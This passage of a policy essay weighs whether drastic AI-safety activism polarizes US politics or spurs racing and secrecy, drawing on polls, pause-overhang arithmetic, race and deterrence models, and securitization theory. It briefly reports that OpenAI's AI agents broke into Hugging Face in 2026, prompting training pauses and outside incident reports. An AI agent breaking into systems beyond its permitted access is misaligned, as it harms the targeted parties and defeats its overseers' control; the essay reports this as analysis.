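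The accord could narrow the party gap by letting Republican politicians take AI safety seriously without breaking with Trump. It could also move the disagreement to whether the rules should be binding. Early evidence from Georgia suggests that Republican voters haven't adopted Trump's position on that question. In a poll that began eight days after the signing, 61% of Republicans and 82% of Democrats wanted the government to do more to regulate AI instead of leaving companies to regulate themselves (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *Georgians want government to regulate AI; most oppose data centers*, 2026).

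### Whether the parties have moved apart

Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) has the longest series of comparable polls. The table gives the share of each party who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life.

| Year | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45% | 31% | Republicans +14 |
| 2022 | 45% | 31% | Republicans +14 |
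| 2023 | 59% | 46% | Republicans +13 |
| 2024 | 55% | 46% | Republicans +9 |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% | Democrats +1 |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% | Democrats +7 |

The partisan gap in worry about AI is smaller than it was in 2023, but it has reversed, which matters more. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports that in 2022 and 2023 Republican local officials supported AI regulation less than Democratic ones did, even though the two groups had fairly similar views of AI's effects. Republican voters at the time were more worried about AI than Democratic voters. The party with the more worried voters therefore had the officials less supportive of regulation, which kept the issue from settling into the usual partisan pattern. Now Democrats are both more worried and more favorable to regulation.

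Between 2023 and 2026, concern about AI rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans. The views of other Democrats and Republicans did not change significantly. This pattern would appear if people were adopting their party leaders' views, since liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans tend to follow those leaders most closely.

Republican concern about AI had fallen nine points by 2025. It fell only one more point in the following year, when the hunger strikes, the lockdown at OpenAI and the firebombing took place. The return of a Republican president who favored AI explains the decline better than these extreme acts do, though part of the decline came before he took office.

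The Annenberg Public Policy Center happened to survey mostly the same people before and after the firebombing, in February and March and again in June and July. Its *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026) shows that the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 53% to 58% among Republicans and from 77% to 80% among Democrats. These changes could be due to chance, and other events, such as the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos, may have offset any harm from the attack. Still, the results make a large drop in Republican support for regulation unlikely.

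There are signs that the parties have split further since then. In a YouGov (2026) poll at the start of June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. By late September, about three quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans thought it was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Between the two polls, slowing AI down went from a demand made by activists to one made by company heads and opposed by Trump. Different pollsters ran the two surveys and worded the question differently, so the size of the change is uncertain, but a widening gap is what we would expect from cue-taking.

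### Populist demands and technical proposals

Some campaigners hope to escape the party split through populism. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* (2026) quotes the journalist Jasmine Sun, who defines AI populism as the view that AI is an "elite political project to be resisted". Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute told the Inquirer that AI was the only issue on which Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders were fighting for the same thing. All four, along with labor unions and a conservative think tank, had endorsed a declaration of AI priorities that included keeping humans in charge and holding companies accountable.

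None of the four leads a party, and the declaration is broad enough to cover very different policies. Polls on specific questions better show which positions have support in both parties. The polls below come from the Program for Public Consultation's *Large Bipartisan Majorities Agree on Proposals for Regulation* (2026); Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks*, about a poll by the campaign group Demand Progress; the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*; Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026); Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026); and The Pulse of NH.

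| View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create a federal agency for AI | 85% | 79% | 6 | Program for Public Consultation |
| Big technology companies have too much influence over AI policy | 81% | 74% | 7 | Common Dreams |
| Review the most advanced models before release | 76% | 64% | 12 | Fort Worth Star-Telegram |
| AI poses a high risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% | 16 | The Pulse of NH |
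| Coordinate AI rules with other countries | About 60% | About 40% | 20 | Fox News |
| Oppose data centers in their community | 76% | 52% | 24 | Talking Points Memo |

Technical proposals have about as much bipartisan appeal as resentment of big companies, and more than opposition to data centers. Of the radical demands, a treaty has the least. When Fox News asked voters to choose between coordinating with other countries and acting alone, most Republicans chose acting alone. The Program for Public Consultation, however, found that large majorities in both parties support international treaties on large AI programs. Support therefore depends heavily on how the question is worded, and opponents of a treaty will use Fox's wording.

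Populist demands do better in elections than these gaps suggest. Voters approved 40 of the 41 measures limiting data centers in November 2026, including some in Republican states such as Kansas and North Dakota, according to Talking Points Memo. Ohio's measure banned their construction outright. Such a ban is at least as radical as a pause on training, and it passed because a ballot measure has no party label, so voters can support it without changing sides. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found in exit polls that most Republicans opposed a data center in their area but still voted mainly for Republicans. The issue did help Democratic candidates, though.

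### What moderates gain and lose

This anger helps moderates by making legislators afraid of voters. Alex Jacquez, of the progressive group Groundwork Collective, told NDTV Profit that on AI, members of Congress would fear voters more than industry money. Moderates also have new allies. Lau and colleagues describe one of them, a House caucus on AI safety with two Democratic chairs and one Republican.

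Safety advocates may lose control of the public debate about AI. Between Annenberg's two surveys, opposition to local data centers rose from 49% to 61%, but the share of people who wanted more AI regulation rose only from 65% to 68%. Anger about data centers brought little new support for the policies that most safety advocates want. If Democratic politicians become the main voices against AI companies, moderates will find it harder to recruit the Republicans whose votes they need.

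Moderates can't keep AI safety from becoming partisan simply by staying away from radicals. Merve Hickok, head of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, told the Inquirer that the money going to the opposing camps had polarized the field, and much of that money belongs to moderates. Opponents can plausibly accuse a safety group funded by Anthropic's allies of serving a company, but they can't say the same of a group of Ohio farmers. Public First's support for Republicans such as Celeste Maloy of Utah, who has a bill on nuclear risks from AI, is a sensible precaution, because a Republican voter is more likely to accept a testing law from her than from Sanders.

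### Predicting and detecting a party split

Someone considering a radical demand or protest should ask which politician will endorse it first, and whether that endorsement would put off the other party. A demand for something one party already dislikes, such as international coordination, starts at a disadvantage that better wording may not fix. It also matters how the likely opponents treat mild proposals. A White House that calls a transparency bill unfixable can't become much more hostile, but a radical demand might make Republican state legislators much more hostile than they are now.

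If an extreme measure has polarized the issue, politicians or attack ads will cite it by name, and cosponsors from one party will give it as their reason for leaving a bill. Voters who follow politics closely should change their views first. In two separate polls, each of 500 Democrats and 500 Republicans, the gap between the parties would have to change by about 9 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The gap should also grow faster than it did before the measure, because liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans were already moving apart.

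## Whether drastic measures cause racing and secrecy

Developers and foreign governments also react to extreme measures, and they can directly make AI more dangerous by training faster or hiding their work. Critics say that warnings attract people to the technology, and that a pause lets someone else take the lead or leads to a sudden jump in capability when it ends. They also say that threats of force drive AI projects into hiding and that intimidation makes companies share less with outsiders.

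### Warnings that attracted builders

In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.) Altman said Yudkowsky got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding, and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing a critic, so his claim needs checking against what founders have said elsewhere.

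DeepMind's early history supports the part about funding. Demis Hassabis says he and Shane Legg used the 2010 Singularity Summit, a conference organized by Yudkowsky's institute, to meet the investor Peter Thiel, who then backed them. But both men were already interested in AGI. Hassabis says he had been working toward it since his teens, when he played chess and programmed games, and Legg had finished a doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines in 2008. Legg kept building AI even after calling it his number one risk for the century in a 2011 interview on LessWrong.

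The claim fits OpenAI better. In May 2015 Altman emailed Elon Musk that he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Musk has said he backed OpenAI because he thought Google's Larry Page was careless about the danger. Both men were alarmed, thought a halt was impossible, and distrusted Google, the leader in the field, so they started a competitor.

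Advanced AI would probably have been developed even without Yudkowsky. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Without him there might have been one fewer serious competitor, or a slower start, but nobody can say how much slower.

This history also involves essays, books and conferences rather than drastic measures; nobody was calling for airstrikes in 2010. When the radical demands came in 2023, ChatGPT had already shown investors AI's commercial potential. Musk incorporated his own AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the pause letter that he signed, so the letter can't have led him to start it.

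### The arithmetic of a one-year pause

The best-known case against a moratorium is Nora Belrose's *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). Belrose, an AI researcher, expected any realistic pause to limit the training of models but leave chip research alone, because so many industries use the same chips. The computing power that a dollar buys had been doubling every two and a half years. At that rate, AI systems would run at least 16 times faster after ten years and 256 times faster after twenty. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, developers could immediately use all the accumulated computing power, known as a compute overhang. She thinks such a sudden jump would be dangerous because researchers make AI safer by testing one model and correcting the next, and the jump would skip the models in between.

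AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* gives two conditions for the jump. The restriction must end suddenly or developers must evade it, and they must then be able to catch up with where they would have been without it.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the computing power used to train leading language models grew about fivefold a year from 2020. On that trend, a developer whose largest training run uses 1 unit of computing power this year would use 5 next year. If the developer paused for a year, the worst case is that it would start a 5-unit run as soon as the pause ended. That run would be as large as if there had been no pause, but the developer would have trained nothing in between.

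Better chips account for little of that growth. At Belrose's doubling time, a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing power each year. The remaining factor of about 3.8 has to come from buying more chips or running them for longer.

| During a one-year pause | Largest run when it ends |
|---|---|
| Chips improve on trend, training budgets stay flat | 1.3 units |
| Chips improve on trend, training budgets double | 2.6 units |
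| Chips improve on trend, budgets grow as if there were no pause | 5 units |

The full jump requires chip factories to keep raising output, developers to keep buying chips for runs they aren't allowed to do, and those chips to be free on the day the pause ends. These assumptions matter more the longer the pause lasts. After three years, the jump would be 125-fold if budgets kept growing and 2.3-fold if they didn't.

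Some estimates are far higher. In a discussion of the LessWrong post *Against argument from overhang risk*, one commenter expects a three-year pause to end in a training run about 32,000 times larger. He multiplies 64 for better chips by 64 for better algorithms and 8 for bigger budgets. His figure for chips assumes three generations of fourfold improvement, based on a comparison of only two graphics cards. Belrose's trend gives 2.3 instead of 64. The gain from algorithms also wouldn't arrive all at once, because during the pause developers could use better algorithms in the models they were still allowed to train.

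The post itself makes the more basic reply that a pause would reduce demand for everything that goes into AI. Chipmakers would invest less, factories would expand more slowly, and fewer people would enter the field. Commenters answered that existing models already earn money, so companies would keep buying chips to run them.

That answer looks stronger now than it did when the post was written in 2023. PC Gamer's *The compute bottleneck is massively under appreciated says Google AI Studio lead* reports that demand for AI computing far exceeds supply and that TSMC, which makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, appears close to its maximum capacity. A leaked Google slide called for doubling computing capacity every six months. Chip buying would therefore probably continue through a pause on training. But the chips would be in use by paying customers, and a developer that wanted to start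 a giant training run on the first day after the pause would have to take them away from those customers.

AI Impacts points out that a very large training run goes better if the developer did one a tenth of the size a year earlier. Revenue, staff and AI tools that speed up research also grow with each model, and a paused developer would have less of all three. It would therefore be unlikely to catch up completely, even with enough chips.

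### Looking for an overhang in other technologies

If overhangs were common, we would expect to see them in other technologies. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a search through several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where progress followed a steady trend, paused because of an outside cause, and then grew rapidly back to the trend.

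The closest match was the land speed record. The Second World War stopped progress on the record in 1939, but engineers went on developing engines, including the jet engine for aircraft. The record was broken in 1947, then changed little until 1963, when a jet-powered car first broke it. Two years of very rapid gains followed, though they didn't quite reach the old trend. Record-breaking cars are a hobby for a few rich people and account for almost none of the demand for jet engines, so the halt in record attempts didn't slow engine development. AI developers, however, are among the chipmakers' largest customers, so a pause in AI development could slow progress in chips.

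AI Impacts suggests that overhangs are rare partly because governments seldom lift bans completely. After the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research, the rules for scientists remained stricter than before. A ban also scares off investors and students, who may not return.

American AI policy fits poorly with the first of these reasons, since Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI as soon as he took office. A moratorium imposed by executive order might end just as abruptly under the next president, while one imposed by Congress or a treaty would be harder to undo. AI Impacts recommends a ceiling on computing power that rises gradually, or safety audits of training runs, rather than a ceiling that expires all at once.

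### Who gains while others wait

The other objection to a pause is that some countries or companies won't observe it. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a summary of a 2023 debate about pausing, describes two versions of this worry. If the United States pauses and China doesn't, China will have caught up by the end of the pause and nothing else will have changed. If only some companies comply, they will be the ones that care most about safety, so the pause will put only them at a disadvantage.

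Belrose also expects secrecy. Illegal laboratories in the pausing countries would rent computing power abroad, and the researchers least worried about safety would work remotely for foreign companies. Legal laboratories would look for loopholes in the definition of a banned model. Inspectors would find it harder to catch violators as hardware got cheaper and smaller.

This objection conflicts with the overhang objection, because the more a developer can catch up after a pause, the less ground it loses to rivals and the larger the sudden jump in capabilities. For example, a country with a six-month lead might pause for a year while its rival continues. If it can't catch up at all, it ends six months behind, with no jump. If it catches up completely, it regains its six-month lead in a sudden jump. If it recovers half the lost year, the two countries end level after a smaller jump. Critics can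 reasonably worry about some of each, but they can't assume both the full loss of ground and the full jump.

If both countries paused, the leader would not lose its lead, but the pause could still leave an overhang. Belrose doubts that such a pause is possible and thinks it would be harmful anyway, because the powers needed to enforce it could lead to permanent tyranny.

### What rivals did when OpenAI and Anthropic paused

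AI companies' own pauses in 2026 were a small test of this, though campaigners had nothing to do with them. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until August 28, it said in September in "Path to Astra". Anthropic wrote on August 31, in "Improving our alignment and security efforts", that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, after another incident, OpenAI said it would stop training its most capable models until it had better safeguards, the Associated Press reported. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters.

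Rivals continued to release and announce models. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released an experimental model on August 21, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30. But companies plan releases months ahead, so these dates would be about the same whether or not anyone had sped up. Even Mark Zuckerberg, who doubted the need for an industry-wide slowdown, said Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns.

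The lead may be shifting to Anthropic. On September 7, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 were tied at 53 on the index that the firm Artificial Analysis uses to compare models. By September 29, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. Anthropic must have done most of the work on that model before OpenAI's second pause, so the pause didn't cause the gap. But because OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it had no new release ready to close the gap.

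The test provides almost no evidence about overhang. At fivefold growth a year, two weeks add about 6% to the size of the largest training run, too little to detect in a new model's abilities. Rivals also had little reason to speed up, since they could expect OpenAI to resume within weeks. They might behave very differently if one country imposed an indefinite moratorium. The pauses do show that a leading company can stop some of its training without an obvious rush by its rivals, which nobody knew from experience in 2023.

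### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the standard account of why competitors neglect safety. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

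A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the rival. When e = 0, the team doesn't care which of them succeeds, and when e = 1, it considers the rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. With μ = 1 and e = 1, each chooses a safety level of s = 0.5. If a team then cuts safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by one point, and a win is worth 0.5, so the expected gain is half a point. The cut also makes a disaster one point more likely if the team wins, which happens half the time, so the expected loss is also half a point, and neither team gains by changing its safety level. In general, s = μ/(en), where n is the number of teams, up to a maximum of 1.

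From Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, with μ = 1, the chance of disaster is:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity makes disaster more likely in every column. Adding teams also raises the risk in these cases, though it can lower the risk when μ is large and teams know only their own capability. An extreme measure that makes two governments more hostile to each other would therefore increase the danger even if nobody's technology changed.

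When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader chooses a safety level, s, equal to its lead divided by e. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.4 ahead chooses s = 0.4, and one that is 0.1 ahead chooses s = 0.1. This strengthens the objection that a one-sided pause could shrink the leader's advantage, because a smaller lead would also make the leader less careful when it resumes.

Surprisingly, teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model take the fewest risks when they know nothing about where they stand, because a team that learns it is behind, or that a rival is close, has more reason to gamble. Secrecy among developers might therefore make a race slightly safer. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy also makes it harder to build the trust teams need to reach any agreement. Their model also leaves out inspectors and outside evaluators who could catch a fault before release.

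### When pausing is in a state's own interest

In the model, a disaster is never worse than losing to a hated rival. Roussel and colleagues drop that assumption in their 2026 preprint, which credits expert warnings with political results. In their model, two states each choose to pause, which is completely safe, or to race, which carries a 15% risk of disaster if the racing state wins. The harm from a disaster, C, is a multiple of the value of winning safely and can be as large as a state believes it to be.

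Roussel and colleagues' formulas give thresholds for C when two equally capable states see the contest as winner-takes-all, with little uncertainty about whether the technology can work (0.1 on their scale). If C is below about 1.6, both race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each would pause if it trusted the other to pause, and would race if it didn't. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. But if one state is 0.2 ahead and C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

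These figures suggest that a moratorium needs trust, verification or both, but not altruism. They also show how a warning could make a pause either more or less likely. If the winner's advantage is 0.5 instead of 1, so that the loser keeps half the benefit of a safe win, two equal states will pause together once C reaches 0.3. Persuading a president that uncontrolled AI would kill everyone raises C, but persuading them that whoever builds it first will rule the world raises the winner's advantage, and a pause then requires a higher C. This distinction matters for how campaigners write, because Altman and Musk acted on the fear that the wrong people would build it first.

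A moratorium turns out better in the model than it would in real life, because "pausing" in the model is closer to careful development than to a complete halt. When both states pause, one of them still goes on to win safely, and a state that pauses while an equal rival races still wins about 18% of the time. Roussel and colleagues also acknowledge that the model has only two players, that states decide only once and cannot choose a middle course, and that each state acts as a single person, even though a president facing an election might care more about the next two years. In a model from RAND, an American policy research institute, states similarly weigh the benefit of moving first against the risks. None of these models shows what weights leaders actually use.

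### Threats of force and hidden data centers

Yudkowsky's treaty would have governments bomb a data center that broke the ban. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, which needs no treaty. Each great power would threaten to sabotage any rival's project that looked likely to escape control or give that rival total dominance, and fear of sabotage would keep all of them from attempting one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes how such sabotage could escalate, from cyberattacks and corrupted models to the destruction of data centers or chip supply chains.

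The obvious response to such a threat is to hide or protect the target, and experts already recommend it. Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for RAND, wants the United States to promise not to attack China's AI projects, but also to conceal, disperse and harden parts of its own AI infrastructure and build in spare capacity, so that a first strike couldn't disable it. His colleagues Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want an AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack. These are analysts' proposals, so they show how people who take the threat seriously think, but not what any government has done.

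Mazarr gives several reasons to doubt that MAIM would work. Neither country could hit hundreds of targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, so the threat isn't credible. No clear threshold separates ordinary progress from an emergency, and a state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could block the strike. He expects progress to be gradual and uneven, with no single moment that would justify a war.

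AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* adds that spies can miss a real advance or mistake normal activity for a threat. The second error may be more common. If 2% of the projects a country watches are dangerous, and its analysts flag 80% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the rest, only about one in seven flagged projects is dangerous. Secrecy makes false alarms more likely, because analysts have less information and a hidden project looks suspicious.

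Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that the dangers critics blame on MAIM come from the AI race itself. Countries would spy on each other and consider sabotage even without MAIM, so it is better to agree on warnings, steps of escalation and inspections. They think AI projects are hard to hide, because leading data centers are too large and give off too much heat to put underground easily. Hardening data centers takes time and money that would otherwise go into research, so even a country that ignored the threat of sabotage would race more slowly. A country that hardened its projects and refused to talk would also reveal its intentions.

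Hendrycks and Khoja disagree with Mazarr mainly about whether hardening comes first. They want countries to avoid it because it looks like preparation for a bid for dominance, while Mazarr regards it as the main source of stability, much as hidden submarines protected each side's nuclear deterrent. If countries follow Mazarr's advice, public threats of sabotage will have made AI projects harder to see. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford reads the proposal as assuming that superintelligence leads to world domination. He and Oscar Delaney doubt that one country could pull so far ahead. If they are right, states have less reason to attack rivals' AI projects or hide their own.

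Nuclear history offers some evidence. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in 2011 that Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 led Saddam Hussein to start a secret and better-funded weapons program. Iran later built an enrichment plant inside a mountain. But Syria doesn't seem to have restarted its program after Israel bombed its reactor in 2007. Force can therefore end a program or drive it into secrecy, probably depending on how badly the government wants the technology and whether it can afford to start again. The United States and China want AI very badly and can afford to start again several times, so force would probably drive their programs into secrecy.

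A treaty could reduce the incentive to hide if members got something for admitting inspectors, such as access to chips or a guarantee against attack. MAIM in its simplest form offers only the threat of attack. Neither proposal is likely to cause much hiding until a government adopts the threat as policy, since a government would hardly move its data centers in response to an article.

### Whether intimidation closes companies' doors

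AI companies had begun withholding technical details before anyone blockaded them. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it left the model's size, training data and computing power out of the technical report, citing competition and safety. The pause letter came out the following week. Companies have stronger reasons to keep such details from competitors and thieves than from protesters.

Intimidation does change physical security. Wired reported that during its November 2025 lockdown, OpenAI advised employees to take off their badges when they left the building and not to wear the company's logo. That makes staff harder for strangers to identify, but it doesn't reduce what the company tells evaluators or regulators.

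Events since the firebombing of Altman's home in April 2026 do not fit the prediction that drastic measures make AI companies more secretive. In August, METR and Redwood Research published reports on the Hugging Face break-in alongside OpenAI's own. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators. Companies may have become more open with trusted experts and more guarded with everyone else, but the alarming behavior of their own AI agents explains the greater openness better than any protest does. Fear could still be keeping companies from disclosing some information, such as the locations of facilities or the names of safety staff, and outsiders would not see what was withheld.

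Sustained intimidation can make researchers more secretive. After years of threats and attacks by extremists, many British universities and companies avoided talking about their animal experiments. In 2014, after the police had broken up the worst of the extremist groups, more than 70 organizations signed a public agreement to be more open. The violence probably made it harder for lawful critics to learn what happened in the laboratories. AI safety groups depend even more on access, because outside evaluators can't test an unreleased model without the company's help. They haven't lost that access after one firebombing, but they might after a campaign of attacks.

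### Checking a proposal for these effects

A draft moratorium should first specify how it ends, because a limit that rises in steps leaves much less room for a sudden jump in AI development than one that expires on a fixed date. It should also say whether it covers chip production and which countries within a year or so of the leader would be exempt. A proposal that involves force should be judged by whether a country that opens its data centers to inspectors ends up safer than one that hides them.

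Racing would shorten the time between the end of a model's training and its release. If rivals cut that time after a pause begins elsewhere, or drop tests they used to run, the pause has probably made them less careful. A burst of releases is weaker evidence, because companies schedule releases far ahead. An overhang would be visible before the pause ended, as developers stockpiled more chips than their customers were using.

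Secrecy is harder to measure than racing, but evaluators know when companies give them less access. METR and similar groups could publish, every few months, how many unreleased models they were allowed to test and how long they had. If access fell at several companies soon after an attack, and no new security breach or legal change explained it, that would be strong evidence that intimidation had made the companies more secretive.

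## What follows when AI risk is treated as a national security threat

Governments can hide AI development too, and they have more power to do it than companies. They are most likely to hide it if they see advanced AI as a matter of national survival. People who warn that AI could cause human extinction want officials to take the danger seriously, but an official who does may conclude that the country must build the most powerful AI first.

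### How an issue becomes a matter of survival

Political scientists call the process of turning an issue into a security threat securitization. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, which explains why governments treat some dangers as emergencies and not others. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), a summary of the theory, compares terrorism with traffic accidents, which kill many more people each year. Governments handle road deaths through ordinary policy, but since September 11, 2001 they have used terrorism to justify mass surveillance and wars.

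In securitization theory, a speaker declares that something valued, such as a nation, faces a threat to its existence. If the relevant audience accepts this, the government can take exceptional measures that the audience would normally reject, such as suspending civil rights. A declaration that the audience doesn't accept is only a "securitizing move".

Yudkowsky's Time article was a securitizing move because it declared that AI threatened everyone on Earth and proposed an exceptional measure, airstrikes. But the people who succeed with such moves are usually ministers or others in authority, and he held no office. The company heads who signed the 2023 extinction statement had more authority, but they asked only for the risk to be a global priority. Governments could respond to that through ordinary politics, with testing institutes and summits.

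The audience is the hardest part of the theory to apply. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the research, distinguishes an audience's moral support from a formal mandate, such as a vote in a legislature. In 2003 Tony Blair won Parliament's approval to invade Iraq without the British public's support. AI has been closer to the reverse, since 70% of American voters in the 2023 poll agreed that extinction risk should be a global priority, but Congress has authorized no emergency measure. The review also notes that scholars have no agreed test for whether an audience has accepted a claim. Some look for a change in policy, but policies can change a little or a lot.

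### Humanity or the nation

The theory does not specify what is under threat. *Nathan A. Sears (1987–2023)*, a memorial post on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the abstract of his dissertation on why states fail to act against dangers to all of humanity. Sears, a political scientist, studied the control of atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention, and AI since 2014. He argues that great powers can agree on restraint when they see a danger to humanity, but fail to when they fear a rival more than the danger itself.

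It also matters where people think the danger comes from.

| Under threat | Danger comes from a rival who builds AI | Danger comes from the AI itself |
|---|---|---|
| The nation | Build it first | Agree to stop, for the country's sake |
| Humanity | Let the most trustworthy country build it first | Agree to stop, for everyone's sake |

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He expected the American government to take charge of AI in a secret national project within a few years. He accepted that people could lose control of superintelligence, but thought that a lead of a year or two over China would leave time to make it safe. "Superintelligence is a matter of national security, and the United States must win," he wrote. Later that year, a congressional commission on China recommended a program like the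 Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence.

A secret, state-led AI project would cut off outside critics. Evaluators such as METR could publish nothing about it without permission. In June 1945 a group of Manhattan Project scientists urged the government to demonstrate the bomb before using it on a city, but they had to do so in secret, and the public learned of it only after the war. The Manhattan Project was started to beat Germany to the bomb, but it continued even though the Allies had good evidence by late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near building one. A state-led AI project might similarly keep going after its rival fell behind.

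The view that AI threatens national security has an advantage in spreading over the view that it threatens humanity, because restraint needs at least two governments and a race can start with one. Suppose two governments accept a warning about AI, and each independently has a 60% chance of seeing the danger as one to humanity. The chance that both will is 36%. In the other 64% of cases, at least one sees a national threat and starts to race, which gives the other a reason to follow. Real governments watch each other, so their choices would be less independent, but a campaigner would still have to persuade both.

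### Restraint as a national interest

Concern for national security can also lead to restraint. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume, as an advocate of racing would, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and put survival first. They argue that a race would then make war between great powers more likely, because no rival would wait to be overpowered. They also expect racing to make loss of control more likely and to undermine liberal democracy. They therefore call the situation a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

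Suppose each government gets 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. If a government thinks the other will hold back with probability q, it expects 4q from holding back and 3q + (1 − q) = 2q + 1 from racing, so it should hold back if q is above one half. In a prisoner's dilemma, a government would get more from racing alone than from both holding back, say 5. It would then expect 4q + 1 from racing, which is always more than 4q, so it would do better to race even if it trusted the other to hold back.

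Aschenbrenner and *The Manhattan Trap* therefore disagree mainly about the value of racing while the rival holds back. That value is low, and restraint is possible, if the winner will probably lose control of what it built, but it is high if engineers can make AI safe with a year's lead. A warning about loss of control makes such racing less attractive only to officials who believe the warning applies to American AI as well as Chinese AI.

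Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, argue that race rhetoric carries risks beyond those of an actual race, such as encouraging people to cut corners on safety. But they accept that the rhetoric partly reflects national ambitions and real competition for talent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

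### How a call for airstrikes could tip the choice

*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* analyzes 25 statements about AI by government agencies, technical organizations and the media, and finds two ways of talking about the subject. In the first, speakers name concrete adversaries, which makes extraordinary measures seem legitimate. In the second, they describe risks that ordinary regulation can prevent. A call for a testing law fits the second, but a call to bomb a data center fits the first because the country where the data center is located becomes the adversary.

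A demand to bomb data centers could push officials toward a race to develop AI, even without misleading them. The bombing would fall to defense ministries and intelligence agencies, which spend most of their time on rival states. They would need to know which foreign data centers mattered and how to protect their own. An official might also reason that if AI is important enough to go to war over, their own country should have it.

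Yudkowsky wrote that nobody should frame AI risk as a conflict between national interests, but officials can accept his estimate of AI's power and reject the rest. Concerns about extinction and national security also mix easily. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes deterrence by sabotage, and one of its authors, Dan Hendrycks, runs the organization that published the extinction statement.

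No official appears to have cited the airstrike proposal as a reason to build AI faster. Aschenbrenner and the congressional commission arrived at the idea of a national project much more directly, out of fear of China. The tipping effect is plausible but so far has no clear example, and the White House, which laughed at the extinction warning in 2023, showed no sign of overreacting to it.

### Why some limits may need security agencies

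Defenders of a security approach answer that an ordinary regulator can't enforce a limit on AI abroad. Somebody has to find undeclared data centers, track smuggled chips and decide what to do about a country that cheats. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit long-range missiles in 1972, each checked the other's silos with spy satellites. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature the same year, had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a large weapons program after joining it.

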